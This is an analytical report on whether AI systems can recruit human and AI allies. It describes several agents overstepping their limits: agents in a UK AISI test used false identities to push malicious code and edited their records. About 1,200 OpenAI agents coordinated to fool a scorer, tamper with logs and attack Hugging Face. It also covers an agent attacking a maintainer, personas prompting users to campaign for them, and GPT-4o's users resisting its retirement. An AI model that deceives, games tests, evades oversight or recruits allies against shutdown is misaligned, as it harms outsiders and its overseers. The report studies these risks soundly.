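Familiarity may also explain some of the trust. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, the users saw it much as they saw their own companions. But they had already shown that they could bond with a chatbot, so other people might respond differently.

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) randomly assigned 296 new university students to text a chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. Only texting another student reduced loneliness. According to a University of British Columbia news release, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to keep texting a person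 after the study.

The other trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had 183 participants either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chats had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. Neither trial tested whether people would do what the chatbot asked, so the results don't contradict Gressel and colleagues, but they suggest that empathetic messages alone don't create a strong bond.

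### From trust to action

Gressel and colleagues measured trust in each partner only once, at the end of the week, so their experiment can't show whether the agent built trust gradually or made a good first impression and kept it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports the second possibility. In repeated question-and-answer trials, people's trust in AI was high from the start, and bad advice lowered it more than good advice raised it. If that also holds for friendships, a system would need less skill to gain trust than to avoid losing it.

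Trust may also fail to change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but donated no more or less money after talking to them. The two kinds of adviser recommended almost the same amount on average, about £36, and the AI tended to accommodate the user's own view, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a trusted adviser pushed for something the user didn't want.

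*Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that controlled experiments on these relationships typically last only weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the chatbot service Character.AI for about a year, but only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey. About a quarter of those 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. An AI system that needed its allies for a year could lose contact with some of them in the same way.

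## Users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o

Thousands of users protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, and some were still campaigning for it in October 2026. GPT-4o gained far more supporters than the AI agent that had to ask people to install an app in the week-long trust experiment, but no one has shown that GPT-4o asked its supporters to defend it. Whether their campaign counts as recruitment depends on whether the model got them to act.

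### Removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Users began protesting within hours, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

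A second dispute followed in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could switch to another model partway through an emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Campaigners objected that free users could not choose GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users away from it, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could still use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April.

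The main petition, started in April 2025, had nearly 21,000 signatures just after the model's retirement, according to TechRadar's *« On l'a perdu »* (2026). By 11 October it had 23,930, according to *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ITHome. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Other campaigners asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so that anyone could run it. A February petition for this has only 472 signatures. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group made the same demand and asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the model. ITHome reports no response from OpenAI.

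Developers could still pay to use some versions of GPT-4o in their own software. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

### What users said they had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and marked it for ten themes. About 27% of posts described a bond with the model as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it as a tool. One user, who had named the character in their chats Rui, wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another called the sudden loss of a creative partner "a huge blow to business".

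Even the second group often described something emotional. Lai's definition of practical dependence includes feeling valued and understood by the model. The coders found that feeling in 143 posts and talk of productivity in only 55.

Grief alone may not explain why people organised. Of the 72 posts that plainly complained of losing a choice, 31% also invoked users' rights, compared with 15% of the other posts. The 72 posts were not clearly more likely to use the language of grief or betrayal. Lai suggests that the forced switch turned private grievances into a collective protest. But a complaint about losing a choice is already close to a claim about rights, which weakens the evidence. The sample is also narrow, because ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts.

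A larger study covers the campaign up to March 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gathered 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sort them. About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
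|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and ethics | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared history | 11% |

A post could count under two reasons. The figures are provisional because Wu has so far checked only how the posts were sorted by reason, using one human coder on 200 posts. The coder's agreement with the majority classification from five models ranged from moderate to good.

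Users asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility in 46% of the posts that contained a demand, and asked for access to GPT-4o in 42%. OpenAI's conduct had added to the anger. Wu cites a post by an employee who hoped that the model would die soon. Only 2% of all posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, but people who switched happily had little reason to use the hashtag.

Neither study examined the users' conversations with GPT-4o, so neither shows whether the model encouraged anyone to protest. Lai also kept automated accounts in the sample, and some people may have used GPT-4o to draft their posts. The posts show what campaigners said they valued, but that may not be what made them act.

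### Posting on behalf of a persona

Some users spread messages that a chatbot had written. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes searching by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. She found people who believed they had "awakened" a persona, a character that the model played in their chats. They posted its manifestos, poems and demands for AI rights, often with mystical talk of spirals. Some accounts eventually posted almost nothing else.

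Users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files meant to let a particular persona reappear later or in another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the intended kind of persona. So seeds could spread the style from one person's chats to another's, even on a newer model.

Lopez saw almost none of this before January 2025, then a surge in early April. She suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. Users credited a feature announced on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but the surge seems to have started earlier. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI first removed the model. The timing makes it plausible that GPT-4o helped cause the trend. But Lopez doesn't say how many cases she found, and public posts can also multiply because users copy one another.

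Her claims about what the personas wanted are more speculative. She writes that personas convinced their users to promote the personas' interests and organised projects through them. The posts show that users carried out such projects, sometimes apparently at a chatbot's suggestion, but few transcripts show who proposed what. Users who started a conversation with a seed had asked for an awakened character, and a model that plays along will produce appeals for recognition even if it has no aim beyond continuing the role-play.

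Lopez considers whether the personas are friends, parasites or enemies preparing for a takeover. She thinks they most likely behave mostly like parasites, spreading at their hosts' expense without intending to. She first attributed GPT-4o's return in August to luck and later became less sure, but she offers no evidence that the model planned the campaign. Some later writing is less cautious. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits her with establishing the record and describes the mystical talk as a religion that the model created to propagate itself.

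One commenter on Lopez's post argued that the parasite comparison leaves out what the users believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in distress has an ordinary reason to post on its behalf, and "misguided altruism" might be a better name for this. The commenter thought it would be just as unhelpful to describe Christianity as a text that infects its readers. Lopez replied that a host's willingness doesn't settle whether a relationship is parasitic, and that many users also acted because the chatbot had encouraged them to feel important.

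The commenter's account of the users' motives is better, but it doesn't rule out recruitment. The human allies Karnofsky imagines could also act out of sympathy for AI systems. If a chatbot's false claims about its suffering lead someone to work for it, the work is just as useful to the chatbot even if the person means well.

*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, notes that discussion of parasitic personas has mostly been descriptive and considers what the idea predicts. For example, if personas spread by a kind of natural selection, those that ask users to share them should become more common over time. Counting such requests in a proper sample of chats would test this. As of May 2026, the reply *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* still credited Lopez with fieldwork that nobody else had done in such depth, so her observations lack an independent check.

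### Flattery from training on approval

A model can win loyalty without planning to, because developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their replies. Typically, people compare two replies to the same message, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the second model rates highly.

Suppose a user shares the first chapter of a novel, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that praises it to one that criticises it frankly. A common method of training maximises the predicted score minus a penalty for departing from the original model, much like the formula in Cicero's planner. If *β* is the weight on that penalty, then in the ideal case

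odds of praise after training = odds before × (0.6/0.4)^(1/*β*)

A model that originally praised half of such chapters would praise 69% if *β* is 0.5, and 98% if *β* is 0.1. Real training also rewards other qualities, such as accuracy, and doesn't quite reach this ideal result. Still, a mild preference among raters can become an almost constant habit in the model. Raters also judge the reply immediately, long before a publisher rejects the novel.

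OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after the model began to praise and agree with users excessively, even about plainly dangerous decisions. According to *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, people who tested this version had come back more often, and OpenAI released it even though its safety team had flagged the flattery. That account is second-hand, and its author wrote it with AI assistance. If it is right, the choice between versions may have favoured attachment as well as approval, since people return to a chatbot they are attached to.

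All of this could happen without the model knowing that OpenAI might retire it or that its users might object. It only has to produce replies that people like, and users can become attached after months of such replies. A model trying to recruit defenders might also flatter people, so the flattery doesn't rule out a plan. But training on approval is enough to explain the flattery, and nothing known about the campaign requires a plan to explain it.

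It is harder to say how much live social skill GPT-4o showed. A reply that suits the person should earn more approval than generic praise, so this kind of training could teach a model to read people as well as to flatter them. But Kirk and colleagues found that people formed some attachment to a warm model even when it treated everyone the same way. GPT-4o was also available at any hour and would keep discussing the same subject. The case therefore fits the view that people's dependence on AI matters more than its skill, though skill may also have contributed.

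### Loyal users and useful allies

Attachment to the system is one motive a recruiter could look for in the first step of Karnofsky's route. No one has shown that the #keep4o campaign reached the later steps, in which allies do jobs for the system. The campaigners set their own aims, disagreed about priorities and argued their case in public.

A system would also have had trouble using their loyalty. They were devoted to one version of one model and resented its replacement, so they complained about GPT-5 instead of supporting it. The accounts in Wu's sample published an average of ten posts each, which suggests they would have been poor at keeping a secret. They also lacked power over the decision, and a single engineer with the right access might have been more useful to the model than 23,930 signatures. OpenAI gave way once, when restoring the model was easy, and the campaign gained GPT-4o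 about six more months in ChatGPT.

The counterargument is that much of a recruiter's work is finding willing people, and GPT-4o already had many. Lopez estimates that ChatGPT had 190 million daily users in 2025. If the number was similar in January 2026, 0.1% of it was about 190,000 people. Most of them probably just liked the model. But if one in a thousand would have taken a real risk for it, GPT-4o had 190 potential allies, and the earlier example of secret recruitment needed only five.

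To use these users, a system would have to work out which of them were both devoted and discreet, give each a reason that suited them, and start with a small request. That takes live social skill, though less than winning over a stranger would. Warmth that training produced by accident could therefore reduce the skill needed by a system with a plan.

GPT-4o also lacked the means to organise such a group. Its conversations with different users were separate, so it could not compare candidates or tell two of them to work together. OpenAI could inspect the chats and might have noticed requests for secret favours. Some users partly overcame the separation by copying messages from one persona to another. Lopez found one such exchange that had switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read but any computer can decode. The decoded messages included commitments to preserving life and avoiding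 violence. She presumes that the users could no longer follow the conversation. There is no sign that the chatbots used it to coordinate anything outside the chat.

Later models will probably have accounts of the campaign in their training data. As Lopez points out, even if GPT-4o's rescue was an accident, its successors can learn from it that loyal users may delay a shutdown. Transcripts would be much stronger evidence that a model recruited users than another hashtag campaign would be, particularly if they showed the model bringing up its own retirement unprompted and asking different users for different kinds of help.

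## AI agents dealing with strangers: a shop and two software maintainers

GPT-4o's defenders already liked it when they began to campaign. An agent that does business with strangers has a harder job because the strangers may want something different from it or nothing at all. In three episodes from 2025 and 2026, one agent ran a shop for customers who haggled with it, and two others each tried to get a volunteer maintainer of public software to accept code. The shop agent gave too much away, and both maintainers refused. None of these cases is a controlled experiment, but the people in them were free to walk away, argue back or play tricks.

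### A shopkeeper that could not hold a price

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, it chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and dealt with customers through Slack, a workplace chat service.

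Claudius's customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave. They talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, which many people then used to reduce prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee had asked for a cube as a joke, and others copied the request. Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

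One employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. A discount for nearly everyone is effectively a price cut, and this one loses money on any item with a profit margin below 25%. For example, a hypothetical snack that costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.50 would bring in only $1.88 after the discount. Claudius called the employee's point excellent and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

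Claudius refused some requests, including those for instructions on making harmful substances. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15, replying only that it would keep the request in mind. Resisting influence therefore takes more than a habit of refusing. A good negotiator has to tell sound reasons from poor ones during the conversation and give way only to the sound ones, but Claudius rarely judged a request by its effect on the shop.

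Most of the hidden friend in the week-long trust experiment ran on a version of the same model, and it won more trust than human operators did. So a model can be good at winning people's trust and bad at resisting their influence. Both traits may come from the same training. Anthropic suspects that Claudius granted requests too readily because it had been trained to be a helpful assistant, and the same tendency to accommodate people probably makes a chatbot good company.

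### New tools, fixed procedures and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the shop's second phase, which ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before it placed an order. When someone asked for a new product, it had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

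Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of giveaways fell by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some customers may have got their favours that way instead. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash. A second approver protects a decision only if it can resist the arguments that worked on the first, and these two agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

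The shop largely stopped having weeks in which it lost money. The cause is unclear because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and the staff grew tired of asking for deals. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They made the price depend on research, so a customer's charm or persistence mattered less. Similarly, Cicero was hard to sway because it had a separate planner. Much of a system's resistance can therefore come from how people set it up, and a model that gives in to every customer may resist them once somebody adds a few rules.

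The rules did not cover every trick. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed that their entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. Claudius believed this without evidence. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had become the actual chief executive. Another employee suggested a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them, correctly, that an American law from 1958 bans such contracts.

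Anyone who recruits allies faces similar treatment. An ally who discovers that the system never refuses can ask for more money, then for information about the other allies, then for a change of plan, and might end up in charge of a system like Claudius.

Two things limit how far the shop's results apply to such a system. First, the customers were Anthropic staff, who know how language models fail and enjoyed finding new ways to fool this one, and Anthropic reports no comparison with a human shopkeeper serving the same customers. Second, Claudius got its profit target from a few lines of instructions. It kept refusing requests involving harmful substances, probably because its training covered them, so it might also be harder to talk out of an aim that came from training than out of its prices.

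### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Anyone can propose a change to open-source software, whose code is public. A maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to accept it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he describes what happened in February 2026 after he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun.

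The agent had proposed a change to make matplotlib faster. The project required a human who understood the code to take part in any contribution, and its maintainers had set this task aside to help new programmers learn. Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then attacked him in a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, and it got some facts wrong.

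The agent also posted a link to the attack in the project's discussion, commenting, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting Matplotlib." According to a press report that SoylentNews reposted as *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, another maintainer asked the agent to behave and try to understand the project's policy on AI. Shambaugh told the agent he would extend it grace, but that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice was wholly inappropriate. The agent later published an apology. The maintainers never accepted the code, and in further discussion they decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile.

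The agent failed to judge how its post would be received. Shambaugh objected to the code because the agent had written it, and insulting him could not change that. He had nothing to gain from accepting the code, and giving in publicly would have shown other agents that attacks work. The policy suggested a better approach, which was to involve a person who understood the change. The agent could have asked its human operator, though even that might not have been enough because the task was meant for beginners.

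The post was more persuasive to bystanders. Shambaugh's rough impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually when people had followed a link to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. This shows that an agent can put pressure on someone without winning that person's trust, as long as other people believe what it writes.

Shambaugh was also well prepared. He recognised the author as an AI agent, so he did not fear that an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had already removed his personal details from online data brokers, and he had time to write a reply the same day. A maintainer who was new to this, or who had something embarrassing to hide, might have accepted the code to end the attack.

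### What the operator did

Nobody knows for certain whether the agent acted alone. Its operator left it running for six days after the attack and later came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator calls the project a kind of social experiment. The agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". They deny ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and say that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to act more professionally.

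They also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down" and a crude rule against being unpleasant. The agent could edit this file, and the operator does not know when "Don't stand down" appeared. Shambaugh points out that the file contains none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training.

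He thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours, and the post appeared eight hours in, after more research than a person could have done in that time. But nobody can check the operator's story, and the public record covers only what the agent did on GitHub, the website that hosts the code.

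The episode is weak evidence that the model could not have written something more tactful. If the operator ordered the attack, the bad judgement was the operator's, and we learn little about how well the model reads people. If the agent acted alone, it may have been playing the combative character in its file more than trying to change Shambaugh's mind. The episode is better evidence of what agents are inclined to do, because fairly mild instructions were probably enough for one to attack a real person unasked.

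404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes another agent that publicly complained about people who stopped its work. It wrote several blog posts criticising Wikipedia's editors after they caught and banned it.

### False identities in a security test

The third episode leaves less doubt about what humans asked for. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven AI models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, all on the live internet, in 10 of its 122 runs. Its totals imply this split:

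| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, but this rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents reused what it left behind.

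In the worst case, that agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project because it thought this would help it solve the challenge. It looked up the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. When someone questioned the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to other people, hoping they would run its code. One of them grew suspicious and opened the code in a secure environment. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

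Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI calls this the first time it has seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But the conditions were unusual, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

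It is also unclear whether the agent believed the maintainer was real. AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, does not settle the question, and AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed. An agent that thinks a person is part of an exercise may lie more readily, and may also put less effort into the lie. The uncertainty therefore affects what the case shows about the agent's skill as well as its intentions.

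### Asking before earning trust

The agent could do part of a recruiter's job. It found the people who could make the decision and chose a form of pressure suited to them, since maintainers pay attention to what other users want. But it asked this maintainer for something risky before giving them any reason to trust it, whereas romance-baiting scammers befriend their targets before mentioning money. False supporters do little to create trust, because they are strangers too.

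More successful attacks on open-source software have come from people or accounts that a project already trusted. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) makes this point about two of them. The first is the xz backdoor, a hidden way into computers that was discovered in a widely used compression tool in 2024. The attacker had spent about two years earning trust as a helpful contributor before adding it. The second is Shai-Hulud, a malicious program that spread between software packages through developers' hijacked accounts, which took technical skill but no conversation.

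The agent in AISI's test had little chance to earn trust through months of useful contributions, as the xz attacker did. All of the unsanctioned activity took place within four days. The agent's only task was to solve the challenge it was given, and such contributions would not have helped with that. It may have lacked the patience to earn trust, or it may only have lacked the time.

### When one refusal costs little

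One refusal gives almost no evidence of how often an approach would work. A method that succeeds with 95% of maintainers will still be refused by one in twenty. It would take 59 refusals in a row from maintainers chosen at random to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%.

The people who refused were also good at it, because reviewing strangers' code is part of a maintainer's work, and many maintainers have become warier as AI contributions have multiplied. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), de Icaza estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the proposed changes he receives. In *When the Human Disappears*, Wasser (2026) describes a conference discussion in which fifteen maintainers kept returning to the loss of human connection. A charming human stranger with malicious code might have got no further than the AI agent did. Researchers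 would have to send human and AI strangers to the same reviewers to tell whether an agent failed through its own inability or because of its target's good habits, and none of these episodes offers that comparison. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Failure also harms an agent less than a human recruiter, because an agent can discard its identity and start again elsewhere. That makes the repeated approaches discussed earlier a better strategy for an agent than for a person. MJ Rathbun went on submitting code to other projects after its attack on Shambaugh. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Its attempt had failed with people, but later agents found the accounts and used them.

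Project Vend shows how repeated attempts make manipulation harder to resist. The staff had months to try tricks on Claudius and needed only one to work. A maintainer with a long queue of proposed changes likewise has to catch every malicious one, and fatigue makes a mistake more likely. If each malicious request independently had a 1% chance of slipping through (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success in 100 requests would be about 63%.

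Maintainers have responded by limiting contributions from strangers. Chiang reports that curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying people who report security flaws, and that GitHub now lets maintainers accept proposed changes only from approved collaborators. Chiang argues that such limits reduce the flood of poor submissions but do not solve the problem of trust, because an attacker may already have a trusted account. The limits do change which abilities an attacker needs. An agent that can no longer send code to hundreds of projects as a stranger would have to behave well long enough to become a collaborator, or take over a collaborator's account.

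## AI agents that joined forces in July 2026

The maintainers who refused malicious code had no reason to share the agents' goals. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI asked one another for help instead. About 1,200 ended up cooperating, although OpenAI had meant to isolate each one. Few seem to have needed persuading, so an AI system may need far less social skill to recruit other AIs than to recruit humans.

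*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how this happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

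The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness, but an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Over five days, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer, tampered with some records of their own actions, and in about 700 cases joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

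### One request for help

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note where other agents could see it. In the note, the agent named the task, described the problem in two words and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a shared message board. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages.

The first agent had made no real appeal and offered nothing in return. It didn't realise that the others were following its example, and thought they had all discovered messaging at the same time. Other agents had started a separate board five hours earlier. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that these models had been improvising unauthorised boards since at least May, so the models were already seeking out other agents before this request.

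About ten hours after the first note, an agent with the same task but a much larger budget arrived and asked for the first agent's notes. The first agent handed them over, and the newcomer became a coordinator that sent hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. These are rough estimates.

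Agents that accepted work often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the share among all the agents could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The coordinator had a lot of influence, but the other 21 agents in the sample took part without receiving work from it, directly or indirectly.

### Holds, vetoes and stops

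The agents developed rules for sharing work. An agent could mark a message HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, or STOP to end an activity. Shared tools and files could have an owner who decided what happened to them.

In one case, a file disappeared that only its owner was supposed to replace, and the owner did not answer messages. A teammate with a backup copy looked at how another agent had handled a similar problem, then announced a countdown to restoring the file so that others could veto it. No one did, so it restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and said it would make no changes of its own.

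In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra says that the agents mostly obeyed holds and vetoes. But the rules did not always work. One agent with a riskier proposal allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes, received none and went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and suspected carelessness or malice.

The agents also found a partial substitute for getting to know one another. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted, at least 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Signatures let readers check that messages came from the same agent, but not whether that agent would keep a promise. The agents sent 429 signed messages that day, though at least one recipient acted on a signature without checking it.

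### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk failing its own task. The coordinator often appointed a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into volunteering. Some volunteers also believed they were "poisoned", meaning that the scorer would fail them whatever they did because they had seen an answer obtained by cheating.

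An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in one of these experiments, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was already poisoned and had no score to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A wrote in its reasoning that its "gut says don't throw away" the rest of its budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It decided to go ahead, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

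A second agent hesitated to sacrifice itself because it had a very large budget left and would forfeit its chance of passing. Others urged it to do so immediately. It agreed, writing that its own prospects might already be close to zero and that the sacrifice was therefore "rational".

These two cases are the best evidence that one agent persuaded another. In each, an agent had doubts, received an argument that suited its situation and then gave in. The recruiters therefore showed some ability to adapt an appeal. But agents often posted their budgets and problems on the board, so a recruiter didn't have to draw this information out of them. This resembled the revealed condition in MindGames, where the persuader could see what the target wanted and knew.

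Critics have objected that agents who thought they were doomed gave up nothing. This makes the sacrifices less impressive and means the recruiters had an easy job. But KAM1196A hesitated, so it seems to have put some value on its remaining chance. The agent that invented one type of risky experiment backed out of its own because it estimated a more than 10% risk of ruining its task and expected to learn little.

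The belief about poisoning was wrong. The agents had taken it from the ExploitGym paper, but OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its answer. Hundreds of agents spent days working around an obstacle that did not exist. They shared many blind spots with each other, as the shop agent Claudius and its AI boss did, so a coalition of near-copies may be easy to assemble but bad at noticing its own mistakes.

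### Why the others joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason in the agent's own reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared tools or access | 66 |
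| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the program in its test reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents or returning a favour | 21 |

Nearly all of them expected the attack to help with a problem they already had, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The researchers did not check the labels in detail, so small differences between the rows mean little.

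The agents also joined quickly. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly. They generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One agent acknowledged this but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Seeing its peers take part was reason enough, and none of them had to argue for it.

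Only one agent is known to have refused outright, because it judged the activity malicious. Others may have refused too, since up to about 50 of the 533 did not join quickly. One agent that continued the attack chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, on ethical grounds.

In the clearest case of a successful objection, one agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent, itself prominent in the attack, vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. So this group turned down a chance to try to influence a human outsider, unlike the agent that used false identities against a software maintainer.

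No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

The clumsiest secret recruiter in the earlier example had only a 13% chance of finding five allies without being reported. If 90% of the agents approached agree and fewer than 1 in 400 report it, as the July figures roughly suggest, a recruiter's chance is about 99%. However, the July agents had already been cheating together for hours, so the figures may not apply to agents with no such history. The agents were also near-copies of each other, which tend to make the same choice, so 1,200 of them are much weaker evidence than 1,200 unrelated individuals would be.

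### Shared goals as a substitute for persuasion

Most of the July agents already wanted the same thing and could recognise one another's problem from a few words, whereas a recruiter usually has to find out what a stranger wants. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents understood such short messages because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

Most of the quoted reasoning fits this explanation. New arrivals were excited to find other agents and looked for a way to be useful. One wrote, "Maybe we should join", and named a project it had just read about. Apart from a few explicit trades, the agents shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, and often the discovery didn't help with their own task.

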